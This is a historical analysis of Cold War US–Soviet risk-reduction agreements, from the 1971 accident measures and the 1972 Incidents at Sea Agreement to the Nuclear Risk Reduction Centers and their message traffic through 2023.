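The accident measures became a separate agreement. Two working groups under the SALT delegations worked out the details, one for exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other for improving the hotline. They resolved the major issues by the summer of 1971. The two governments signed the accident agreement and the hotline upgrade on the same day, eight months before they signed the first SALT limits.

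### The text, article by article

The agreement has nine short articles. In Article 1, each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary." These safeguards include coded locks on weapons and rules that no one may handle them alone. A government that considers its existing safeguards good enough already complies, and it does not have to describe them to anyone.

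The next four articles cover warnings.

| Article | Event | When a party must give notice | Who can tell that a notice was due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation | Immediately, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | Mainly the country that had the accident |
| 3 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications | Immediately, if it could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries | Mainly the country whose system raised the alarm |
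| 4 | A planned missile launch beyond national territory and toward the other party | In advance | Both, if the other country can track the launch |
| 5 | Other unexplained nuclear incidents | Never; a party may give notice or ask for information if it thinks this is warranted | Not applicable |

Article 2 also requires the owner of a weapon to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it, but does not require any equipment for doing so. American missiles on test flights carried devices that could blow them up in midair, but missiles on alert did not, so after an accidental launch the United States could have done little except warn Moscow.

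The condition about a risk of nuclear war leaves a lot to each government's judgment. If the agreement had been in force in 1966, the United States could easily have argued that a collision over Spain posed no such risk, and it would not have had to notify the Soviet Union under Article 2. The radar at Thule would have made the case for a notice stronger there, but Washington would still have decided whether to send one. The duty to report accidents might therefore not have covered the two best-known nuclear accidents of the decade.

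Article 3 is also weak because a government that finds signs of interference with its radar has to tell the country most likely to be causing it, which reveals that the interference is working. The more the government suspects its rival, the more reason it has to keep quiet. The rival can't see the government's warning screens, so it may never know that it should have been notified. Any duty to report events inside a secret system has this problem.

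Article 5 adds a general duty to act in ways that reduce the chance of misinterpretation. Article 6 requires urgent messages to go mainly by hotline and lets each side choose the channel for the rest. Article 7 provides for consultations "as mutually agreed," so either government can decline one. The last two articles give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature. The agreement has no provisions for inspections, settling disputes or withdrawal.

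### Which missile tests each side had to announce

Article 4 is the most precise of the warning duties because neither country has to estimate the risk of war to apply it. It covers only missile launches that extend beyond the launching country's territory "in the direction of the other Party."

Suppose the Soviet Union test-fires an intercontinental missile from Tyuratam, its launch center in Kazakhstan, at the test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. The missile flies about 6,300 kilometers toward the Pacific. Because it lands on Soviet soil, the first condition is not met and Moscow does not have to announce the test, even though American radars may track the missile and analysts may want to know what it is.

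A month later, the same crew fires the same type of missile from the same site, but aims it at open ocean about 1,800 kilometers northwest of Honolulu. Moscow has to announce this flight of about 9,700 kilometers in advance because it leaves Soviet territory and heads toward the United States. The launches differ only in where the missile lands, and a test of a new weapon on the shorter route could matter more to the military balance than a routine test on the longer one.

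Many American tests were harder to classify. The United States had no room to fire a missile that far over its own land, so it launched from Vandenberg in California toward Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands about 7,800 kilometers away. These missiles left American territory but set off almost due west, while the nearest Soviet territory lay to the northwest. Article 4 does not define a direction by an angle or a distance, so it could be read narrowly to exempt these launches or broadly to include them. Tests from Florida toward the South Atlantic were clearly exempt because they flew away from the Soviet Union.

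The article also leaves out how far in advance a country must give notice and what the notice must contain. A government could announce a launch an hour ahead without naming the site. Still, each side could watch for the other's launches with satellites and radar, so it had some chance of catching an unannounced one. That makes Article 4 easier to enforce than the duties to report accidents and false alarms.

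### What is known of its use

The launch notices became routine enough for later agreements to build on them. In 1987, the two countries set up centers for exchanging warnings. Their protocol, which the United Nations circulated, listed notices of ballistic missile launches under Article 4 as the first type of message. The 1988 launch-notification agreement (text in Russian Life, 2009) reaffirmed the 1971 obligations and closed most of the gap that had exempted tests like the one at Kamchatka.

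The public record of warnings about accidents and false alarms is much thinner. One message that fits the spirit of Article 2 came in October 1986, the day after an explosion in a missile tube on a Soviet submarine east of Bermuda. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told President Reagan about the accident and assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But the Soviet government had been heavily criticized for its silence after the Chernobyl disaster a few months earlier, so the 1971 agreement may have had little to do with Gorbachev's decision.

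Later false alarms are evidence against the agreement's effectiveness. On November 9, 1979, screens at the American warning center in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because exercise data had got into the live system. Fighters took off before officers established that no missiles were coming. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter after the episode became public. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Moscow kept the incident secret for years.

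Both governments could have defended their silence under Article 3 by arguing that each alarm lasted only minutes and never created a real risk of war. They also had a practical reason to stay silent, since a message during a false alarm might frighten the other side into raising its own alert. But if Article 3 does not cover a false report of a nuclear attack, it is hard to see which alarms it does cover.

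### A narrow agreement without a crisis

The agreement was signed three years and eight months after the Thule crash and more than five and a half years after Palomares, with nothing like the Cuban missile crisis just before it. By the time of the talks, the United States had stopped the flights that caused both accidents, and Semenov's only example of an accident measure involved submarines. The crashes probably made the subject seem more serious, but they do not explain why the two countries signed in 1971.

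A crisis during the negotiations could have delayed the agreement. American troops entered Cambodia in the spring of 1970, while the delegations were in Vienna. Smith told Nixon on May 6 that the Kremlin must have been tempted to suspend the talks. According to Kissinger, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser close to Brezhnev, had said that Moscow would not break off the talks but might have to if the bombing continued.

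The agreement was still narrow and low-cost. It limited no weapons and required each side to disclose little beyond certain test launches and any incidents it considered dangerous enough to report. The more demanding ideas failed because they conflicted with American interests, not because of haste or fear. A patrol limit would have restricted submarines that the United States relied on. Joint systems would have required more cooperation than Washington wanted, and joint action against a third country would have wrecked Nixon's plans for China.

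As with the hotline, the two governments agreed separately on modest measures from a larger negotiation, but this time no crisis pushed them to do so. This weakens the case that crises make agreements narrow. Negotiators may sign the parts they can agree on while still arguing about the rest.

The 1971 agreement shows that rivals can produce a narrow agreement in a fairly calm period, but one case is little evidence of how often they do so or whether crisis-born agreements are narrower on average. Counting any agreement reached within ten years of a crisis as crisis-born would also attribute the 1971 agreement to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which seems doubtful given how much of the 1970 argument was about China and ABMs.

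### The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War

Two years later the superpowers signed an agreement that sounded much more ambitious. In 1972 Brezhnev had proposed that they renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger saw this as a trap, because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army in Europe. He spent about a year turning the proposal into something weaker, and a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, did much of the drafting. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the result in Washington on June 22, 1973.

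The agreement, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (1973), requires the two countries to begin urgent consultations whenever there appears to be a risk of nuclear war between them, or between either of them and another country. They must also consult if a dispute among other countries threatens to draw them into a nuclear war. This is a much weaker version of the Soviet idea from 1970, with talks in place of joint action. Nothing in the agreement affects the right of self-defense or either side's commitments to its allies, so the United States could still threaten to use nuclear weapons to defend Europe.

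In his memoir *Years of Upheaval*, Kissinger calls the 1973 agreement marginally useful and doubts that it was worth the effort, partly because the secret negotiation was so hard to explain to allies and to China. His criticism seems fair, since the agreement covers far more situations than the one from 1971 but gives officials less to do. Under the 1971 agreement, an officer who learns that a test missile will fly toward the United States can tell that a notice is due, while the 1973 agreement requires every effort to avert a nuclear war without specifying what those efforts are.

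The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, faced its first serious test four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war. On October 24, Brezhnev warned Nixon that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region alone if the United States would not join it in enforcing a ceasefire. That night, American officials raised the alert level of U.S. forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, without first consulting Moscow.

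## 1967–1973: The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 also brought large American and Soviet fleets together in the eastern Mediterranean. In May 1972 the two governments had signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, usually called the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for such encounters. The naval historian David Winkler, in the dissertation *Cold War at sea*, calls the war the agreement's first major test and finds that the agreement passed.

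### Collisions and close passes

In the early 1960s, Soviet spy ships that looked like fishing trawlers followed American carriers and often maneuvered aggressively around them. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, points out that a collision was unlikely to lead to shooting because these ships were unarmed. The danger grew later in the decade, when the Soviet navy had more warships at sea.

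On May 10, 1967, the Soviet destroyer *Besslednyi* repeatedly closed in on the American destroyer *Walker*, which was guarding the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan, and the two ships collided. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, one observer counted 14 approaches to within 100 yards before the collision, two of them to within 50 feet. Another Soviet ship hit the *Walker* the next day. *The Walker Incident*, a page about USS *Taylor*, another destroyer in the group, records no casualties and negligible damage. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes of the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

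The Soviets had complaints too. Early in 1968 an American destroyer collided with a Soviet merchant ship, and Kosygin told an American diplomat that the ship would have sunk if the damage had been below the waterline. The diplomat replied that the destroyer had the right of way, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

The United States proposed talks before the *Essex* crash, in March 1968 according to the Federation of American Scientists or in April according to Winkler's dissertation. The Soviet Union accepted more than two and a half years later, in November 1970, and the reason for the delay is unclear. That month, a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* and two Soviet sailors died. The collision may have helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept, but the agreement is at most loosely crisis-born. It followed a long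 run of incidents, none nearly as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis.

### The talks of 1971 and 1972

In February 1971 the National Security Council told American agencies, in *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), to prepare for the talks and to examine the military and intelligence factors in particular. John Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow that October. The two sides reached a provisional understanding that met all the major American aims, partly because the Soviet negotiators agreed to postpone subjects that Warner had no authority to discuss, most of which concerned encounters between aircraft.

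Warner expected the Soviet Union to want a provision on aircraft before giving final approval. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, advised Kissinger that a formal agreement was probably in the American interest, but that the negotiating position had to protect "operational and intelligence interests." A week later, Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered a study of how American military aircraft operated near Soviet aircraft and ships. The final text has rules for both aircraft and ships.

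The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, just before Nixon's summit with Brezhnev in Moscow. McKinney writes that the announcement of the summit had given the talks urgency, so the summit probably influenced the date of signing more than any collision did. Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, signed the agreement on May 25 with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy.

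### What the rules require

The agreement builds on the international rules for preventing collisions, which already applied to warships, by adding rules for what the two navies did to each other deliberately.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ships near each other | Keep well clear, and signal intentions with recognized flags, sounds and lights |
| Formations | Do not hinder the other side's formations, and keep your own out of marked lanes with heavy traffic |
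| Surveillance | Stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and do not embarrass or endanger the ship you are watching |
| Carriers and supply ships | Do not obstruct ships that are launching or landing aircraft or transferring supplies |
| Simulated attacks | Do not aim weapons at a passing ship, launch objects toward it or shine lights on its bridge |
| Aircraft | Approach with the greatest caution; no mock attacks, aerobatics over ships or hazardous objects dropped near them |
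| Dangerous activities | Warn ships and aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead |
| Complaints | Send information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and meet every year to review the agreement |

The agreement's rules are much easier to enforce than the 1971 duty to report false alarms. A captain knows at once when another ship points its guns at his bridge, and his crew can photograph it. Neither navy needs inspectors or has to reveal anything about its own systems.

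The first yearly review, in May 1973, led to a protocol on nonmilitary ships. Each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's merchant and fishing vessels or drop objects dangerously close to them. The protocol did not extend the duties of warships to merchant crews.

### What the two navies left out

The agreement sets no fixed minimum distance but requires a ship on surveillance to "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision" (European Leadership Network, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*, 2016). The Soviet Union had wanted a number, but American officers did not, because they needed to get close to photograph new equipment and pick up signals, and because a captain could treat a minimum distance as permission to come that close. The two governments left the question to a committee, which never settled on a figure.

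There was also a technical argument against setting a fixed minimum distance. Two destroyers 300 yards apart on parallel courses can steam safely for hours. If one turns across the other's bow at that distance, the other ship, making 20 knots, has about 27 seconds to avoid a collision. A minimum distance large enough to make the second maneuver safe would also prohibit a lot of harmless surveillance. Under the vaguer rule, however, the two navies can argue about whether one of them broke it.

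The agreement also barely covers submerged submarines. Surface ships exercising with submarines must warn others that the submarines are there, but no rule governs how submarines behave toward each other. William D. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this gap to American insistence. American submarines secretly followed Soviet missile submarines and collected intelligence near Soviet bases, so they could not signal their intentions without giving themselves away. The danger continued after the Cold War, and American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and 1993.

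The rules apply only on and over the high seas. The two governments disagreed about how far a country's territorial waters extended and what foreign warships could do in them, and rules for those waters would have forced them to settle the dispute.

The agreement did not affect the naval competition itself. In March 1971 Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the U.S. Navy, told a Senate committee that his fleet would lose a conventional war against the Soviet navy, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Congress still paid for a fleet of almost 600 ships in the 1980s.

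### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Winkler writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was building up the fleet and had little reason to overstate the success of an agreement with Moscow. But these are general assessments by American officials and by a historian who relied mainly on such officials. McKinney criticizes Winkler for using virtually no Russian sources, so we know much less about what the Soviet navy counted as an incident.

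Several other things could explain a decline:

- **Fewer encounters.** The American fleet shrank by more than 40 percent between 1968 and 1979. If ships met half as often and had half as many incidents, captains had not become any more careful.
- **Détente.** Relations were improving in 1972 anyway, and both governments had reasons to avoid a confrontation.
- **Experience.** Soviet officials apparently worried that their young officers might do something rash. Those officers had a decade to learn.
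- **Shared interests.** Pedrozo, who opposes a similar agreement with China, argues that the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted free access to the world's oceans.

The 1980s are a useful test of the first two explanations because relations were bad and changes in American strategy brought the fleets into closer contact. Yet Winkler's dissertation finds that both navies behaved correctly and professionally, with small exceptions. Better collision rules are also an unlikely explanation, since warships already had such rules when the *Walker* was hit. Experience and shared interests are harder to separate from the agreement, which probably worked partly because of them.

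The best evidence that the agreement changed behavior comes from complaints about particular practices. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near the island of Sakhalin in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested through the channel in the agreement, and the commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that the harassment stopped. Lehman told reporters in 1983 that the Americans had also changed their procedures after the Soviet navy complained about how American fighters flew up alongside its bombers. These changes are hard to explain by détente or a smaller fleet, and they suggest that the agreement had some depth, since both sides changed what they were doing.

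### Why the yearly meetings continued

Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in two sessions of nine days, and they ran the reviews. Both sides wanted to keep their crews alive, and they could discuss a ship's dangerous turn without first settling who was to blame for the Cold War. Before the first review, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation not to brag or try to learn secrets. When the airline lost the luggage of Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, the head of the Soviet delegation, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it, and Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty to people for the rest of the visit.

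Limited publicity also helped, because neither government had to defend each complaint in the newspapers. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control.

The reviews nearly stopped in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That April, by the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the rules six times in eight days around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that Admiral Thomas Hayward, then head of the U.S. Navy, considered postponing the May review in protest. M. J. Cifrino, a Defense Department legal adviser, argued that Moscow might then accuse the Americans of breaching the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. Cifrino also pointed out that the United States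 was supposed to raise violations at the review.

The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social program. Its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The following year, the Americans took their Soviet guests to a hardware store in Virginia, rather than to New York and Newport as they had in 1979. Cutting the hospitality let Washington show its displeasure while keeping the meeting, which for part of the 1980s was the only direct contact between the two militaries.

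The Soviet navy had its own reason to keep the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy valued dealing directly with the U.S. Navy because this set it apart from the other Soviet services. Each navy could also retaliate for harassment within hours, and buzzing a ship gained it little. Other countries later copied the arrangement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists similar agreements between Moscow and eleven more NATO members, starting with Britain in 1986.

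### The Black Sea collisions and the agreements of 1989

On February 12, 1988, two Soviet warships rammed the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* in waters that the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. The American ships were asserting the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's territorial waters if it does nothing threatening there. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships to do this only in certain lanes, none of which were in the Black Sea.

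The Incidents at Sea Agreement could not have prevented this. The Soviet Union did not accept that the high-seas rules applied in those waters. The United States had sent its ships there to make a legal point and the Soviet ships were there to contest it, so the captains had not misjudged anything. The yearly review was still useful afterward. When a Soviet admiral complained that summer that the American operations were needlessly provocative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin agreed and recommended that the United States back off.

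In June 1989 the top American and Soviet military officers signed the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, which the United Nations published in 1990. It extended the 1972 agreement's approach to land forces and national territory, and covered four peacetime activities: entering the other side's territory by accident or in distress, using lasers dangerously, interfering with command networks, and obstructing forces in a "Special Caution Area." A crew that strayed across a border had to keep trying to make contact, and the other side had to provide instructions and whatever help it could. The crew then had to leave or go to a designated place, where it could contact its diplomats and get help with repairs. These procedures would have suited the case of the American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace in October 1962.

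Other parts of the agreement were weaker. Both sides had to consent to a Special Caution Area, and either could end it. Personnel who detected interference with their command networks could report it to the other side but did not have to. The agreement also preserved existing navigation rights and covered only entry into territory that was unintentional or in distress, so it did not resolve the dispute over the *Yorktown* and *Caron*.

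The foreign ministers dealt with that dispute in September at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They declared that all ships, including warships, had the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. McKinney describes an implicit exchange in which the Soviet Union accepted the American reading of the law and the United States stopped sending warships to assert that right off the Soviet coast.

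## 1980–1988: The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The agreements of 1971 and 1972 required the superpowers to announce some missile launches, but created no office to send or receive the notices. Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in 1982 a few American senators began arguing for permanent centers to prevent nuclear crises and help manage any that broke out. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, but gave them much less to do than the senators had wanted.

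### A proposal from the Senate

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner, who had negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, introduced an amendment to a defense bill. It required the Pentagon to study several ways of reducing the risk of a nuclear confrontation, including "crisis control centers." The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984) summarizes the answer that Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, gave in April 1983. Weinberger backed four other measures:

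- a fax capability for the hotline
- a direct link between the two militaries
- faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other capital
- an agreement among all countries to consult if terrorists caused a nuclear incident

The Pentagon considered a center in a neutral country unworkable and an American–Soviet one premature. It feared that the Soviet Union would use a center to spy and spread false information, and that an extra layer of officials would slow decisions when speed mattered most. It also feared that a center would give Moscow a legitimate way to involve itself in any crisis, including ones it would make worse. Kissinger had resisted the 1970 Soviet proposal about third countries for related reasons.

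Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up a working group that included former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and former secretary of defense James Schlesinger. It asked for round-the-clock centers in both capitals, with direct links to political and military leaders. Each side would post liaison officers at the other's center, as a step toward joint staffing. The two sides would use the centers to discuss nuclear doctrine (when and how each might use its weapons), to prepare for a nuclear incident caused by terrorists or a third country, and to stay in contact during one.

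### The crises of autumn 1983

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. On September 26 the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet officials suspected it might be cover for a real attack, and some Soviet forces increased their readiness. Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war.

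Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) argue in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that these crises gave the senators' proposal momentum. They date the working group's report to several months before the crises, but the Senate committee dates it to November 23, twelve days after Able Archer ended. Whichever date is right, the crises did not produce the idea, which was already in the 1982 amendment.

The crises also do little to explain what the Senate did next. Nunn introduced Senate Resolution 329, which endorsed the centers, on February 1, 1984. Moscow was still keeping Petrov's false alarm secret, and American intelligence did not thoroughly review the Soviet war scare until 1990. The senators did know about the airliner, but the committee's report does not mention it. The committee justified the centers by citing regional wars, state-sponsored terrorism and poor relations with Moscow.

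The events of that autumn may have had more effect in Moscow. After reading the record of an angry meeting between the two foreign ministers about the airliner, Anatoly Chernyaev, a Communist Party official, wrote in his diary that one leader's nervous breakdown could destroy the world in minutes. Chernyaev later became Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that this fear contributed to the Soviet search for nuclear restraint. But one diary entry is thin evidence, and Gorbachev's arrival as leader in 1985 explains the progress that followed at least as well. It also fits Vaynman's argument about leadership changes.

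### From the resolution to the agreement

The Reagan administration did not want to propose the centers in 1984. The State Department told the committee that it preferred to explore the Pentagon's four measures first because they would serve many of the same purposes. The two governments upgraded the hotline that year, but Moscow was unenthusiastic about the military link and the embassy links.

At their Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to let experts study the centers. In *NSDD on Implementation of Geneva Summit Agreements*, Matlock (1986) drafted follow-up instructions for Reagan's approval. They left the American position mainly to the National Security Council staff and told negotiators not to make concessions just because another summit was coming.

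The talks were short. According to the history printed with the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1987), experts met for three days in 1986 and formal negotiations took another three in 1987. A May 1987 White House statement, published by the Reagan Library (1987), names Richard Perle and Robert Linhard as heads of the American delegation. Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, was a well-known skeptic of arms control. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement on September 15.

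The table compares the functions in the Senate resolution, and the working group's plan for staffing, with the text they signed.

| Proposal of 1983–84 | Agreement of 1987 |
|---|---|
| Discuss what to do if a third party uses nuclear weapons | Not included |
| Keep in close contact during a nuclear threat or incident caused by a third party | No duty; either side may send a "good will" message |
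| Share information, voluntarily, about groups that might acquire nuclear weapons or materials | Not listed; a "good will" message could do this |
| Share information about military activities that might be misunderstood in a crisis | Only notices of certain ballistic missile launches |
| Hold a dialogue on nuclear doctrine, forces and activities | Not included; a yearly meeting covers the running of the centers |
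| Exchange liaison officers, and later staff the centers jointly | Each side staffs its own center |

The agreements of 1971 and 1972 already required even the launch notices, so the new agreement added almost no obligations when the ministers signed it.

The agreement created an office in each capital and a satellite fax link between them. The equipment scrambled messages with random data from floppy disks, much as the hotline had done with punched tape. The United States supplied the Soviet terminals and the Soviet Union paid for them. Either side can leave with 12 months' notice.

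### Who narrowed the centers?

Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had scaled back the senators' plan so that Congress could not influence the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov object that, according to CIA reports on the talks, the American delegation suggested various roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises. The Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters.

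Both sides narrowed the plan, at different stages. A White House briefing paper from October 1986, in the Reagan Library's *President Reagan's Trip to Reykjavik* (1986), describes the American proposal as a link for announcing missile launches and military exercises, at least at first. It adds that the more extensive functions Congress had suggested "were not part of Administration's proposal to Soviets." The administration had dropped terrorism, doctrine and crisis management before Moscow could accept or refuse them, and the Soviet delegation then got exercises removed.

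The administration made much the larger cut, but its motive is less clear. The Pentagon's 1983 objections are enough to explain the decision, though officials may also have wanted to shut out Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord* reports that negotiators also considered joint staffing but rejected it as impractical because the centers would contain sensitive communications equipment.

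Some supporters of the centers had also scaled back their aims. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1986), Barry Blechman, who had belonged to the senators' working group, and Michael Krepon proposed that the centers start as clearinghouses for information and plan for nuclear terrorism later. They thought it unwise to use the centers to settle the issues in dispute during a crisis, which they left to diplomats and the hotline. The 1987 agreement looks a lot like the first stage of their plan, but it doesn't commit either side to a later stage.

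According to the briefing paper, Soviet officials at first suspected that the United States wanted the centers to create an "illusion" of progress in arms control. The suspicion was reasonable, because a government that refuses to limit its weapons can point to a new communications link as proof of good intentions. By October 1986, however, the White House thought that the Soviets themselves wanted a modest agreement. The two countries signed the INF Treaty less than three months after the agreement on the centers, so the centers did not replace a deeper deal.

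The two governments took up some of the missing functions elsewhere. In 1989 they agreed to announce one large exercise with heavy bombers each year, at least 14 days ahead. The White House's *US-Soviet Defense and Military Relations* (1988) records that by July 1988 the American and Soviet defense ministers had held two sets of talks outside the centers, on subjects including military doctrine. But Reagan's directive setting up the American center (White House, 1988) ruled out any role in managing crises. It put the center in the State Department, as the Senate committee had wanted, with a Defense Department officer as deputy staff director.

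### The launch-notification agreement of 1988

The centers opened on April 1, 1988. Two months later, during Reagan's visit to Moscow, the two governments signed the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement, which gave the centers a new task. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require another message. The new rule covered Soviet tests that ended at Kamchatka, which the 1971 agreement had exempted, and American tests toward Kwajalein, whose status under that agreement had been unclear.

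The agreement protects each side's most important secrets. A country launching a missile from a submarine has to name only the sea or the quarter of an ocean it will come from, which warns the other side without revealing the submarine's patrol area. The agreement sets no limit on how many missiles a country may test, and it leaves out shorter-range missiles fired from land. It has more depth than the 1987 agreement because it requires new disclosures, but it does not limit either side's ability to build or improve its missiles.

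### From 1,800 messages to 25,000

In its first year the American center exchanged about 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty and the launch-notification agreement. By its tenth anniversary, according to Eric Newsom, then acting assistant secretary of state, the center had sent and received 15,000 notices under nearly 20 agreements. That figure probably refers to a single year, because a ten-year total of 15,000 would average 1,500 a year, fewer than in the first year. Foley (1997) described thousands of messages annually in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Agreement Anniversary*. New START alone later accounted for more than 25,000 messages.

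Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov treat this growth as evidence that the institution could adapt. After the Soviet Union broke up, the American center opened links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. It later exchanged messages with more than 50 countries and international partners, and its work expanded to cover conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents. In 2021 the American government renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

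Their yearly data show what the center was carrying. The counts combine incoming and outgoing messages for all countries.

| Agreement | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,207 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military openness in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,597 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1,191 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 199 |
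| Hague Code of Conduct (missile launches) | 46 | 180 |
| INF Treaty | 12 | 0 |
| Service and miscellaneous | 10 | 12 |

Most of the center's traffic depended on agreements that governments had negotiated separately. When the United States left the INF and Open Skies treaties, messages under them stopped. Of about 33,000 messages between 2017 and 2022, only 76 were service or miscellaneous messages. Adding a subject to the center's work did not by itself produce much communication. There were only 26 notices about cyber incidents in those six years.

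Not all of the other agreements were deep. About a third of the messages in 2022 were sent under the Vienna Document, which requires European and North American governments to share information about their forces and allow inspections but does not limit the size of those forces. Still, the centers mainly served other agreements and did little to bring them about. The INF Treaty was negotiated separately and was nearly finished when Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the 1987 agreement. The centers gave the two governments a ready channel for announcing inspections and missile movements, so they did not have to build one for each treaty.

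A large increase in messages also doesn't mean that the risk of war fell. A treaty that requires a notice every time a missile moves will produce more messages than one that requires a yearly summary, even if both reduce the danger equally. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the counts do not measure risk, but they argue that routine traffic makes communication predictable and gives each side confidence that a message is authentic.

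### September 11 and the Norwegian rocket

The center's best-known non-routine message dates from September 11, 2001. After the terrorist attacks, American forces went on higher alert, which Russian officers might have mistaken for preparations against Russia. The Pentagon's direct link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell Moscow that the United States had gone to DEFCON 3, an intermediate level of alert, and that this was "not directed at Russia."

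The message was the kind of unplanned notice that the "good will" clause allows, and staff on duty could send it at once. Washington also had other ways to explain the alert. President Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, later recalled telling Putin about the alert by phone. The message quickly gave Moscow an official explanation, but nobody can show that Russia would have misread the alert without it.

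Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident on January 25, 1995, when scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the northern lights. The Russian warning system detected it, and President Yeltsin and his military chiefs spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that leaders use to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews watching for missiles.

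The Russian risk reduction center is in the Ministry of Defense, so a notice sent there would have skipped the step at which Norway's notice apparently got lost. The warning would then probably have reached the right people, although staff at the center would still have had to pass it on. But Norway had no arrangement to use the center, and the 1988 agreement did not apply to a research rocket because it covered only American and Soviet strategic missiles. The incident is therefore better evidence of gaps in the agreements than of how well the centers worked.

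The two episodes are reasonable evidence for having a staffed channel that delivers warnings to the military. But they are not a fair comparison of crises with and without such a channel, because in 2001 senior officials were already talking to each other, while in 1995 a few radar operators had only minutes to identify an object.

### The centers after New START

The channel stayed in use, at least for a time, through the worst period in relations since the Cold War. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notices under New START and received 891, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping Russia would return. Both governments said they would continue to announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement.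 Jody Daniel, the director of the American center, said operators were still exchanging test messages several times a day.

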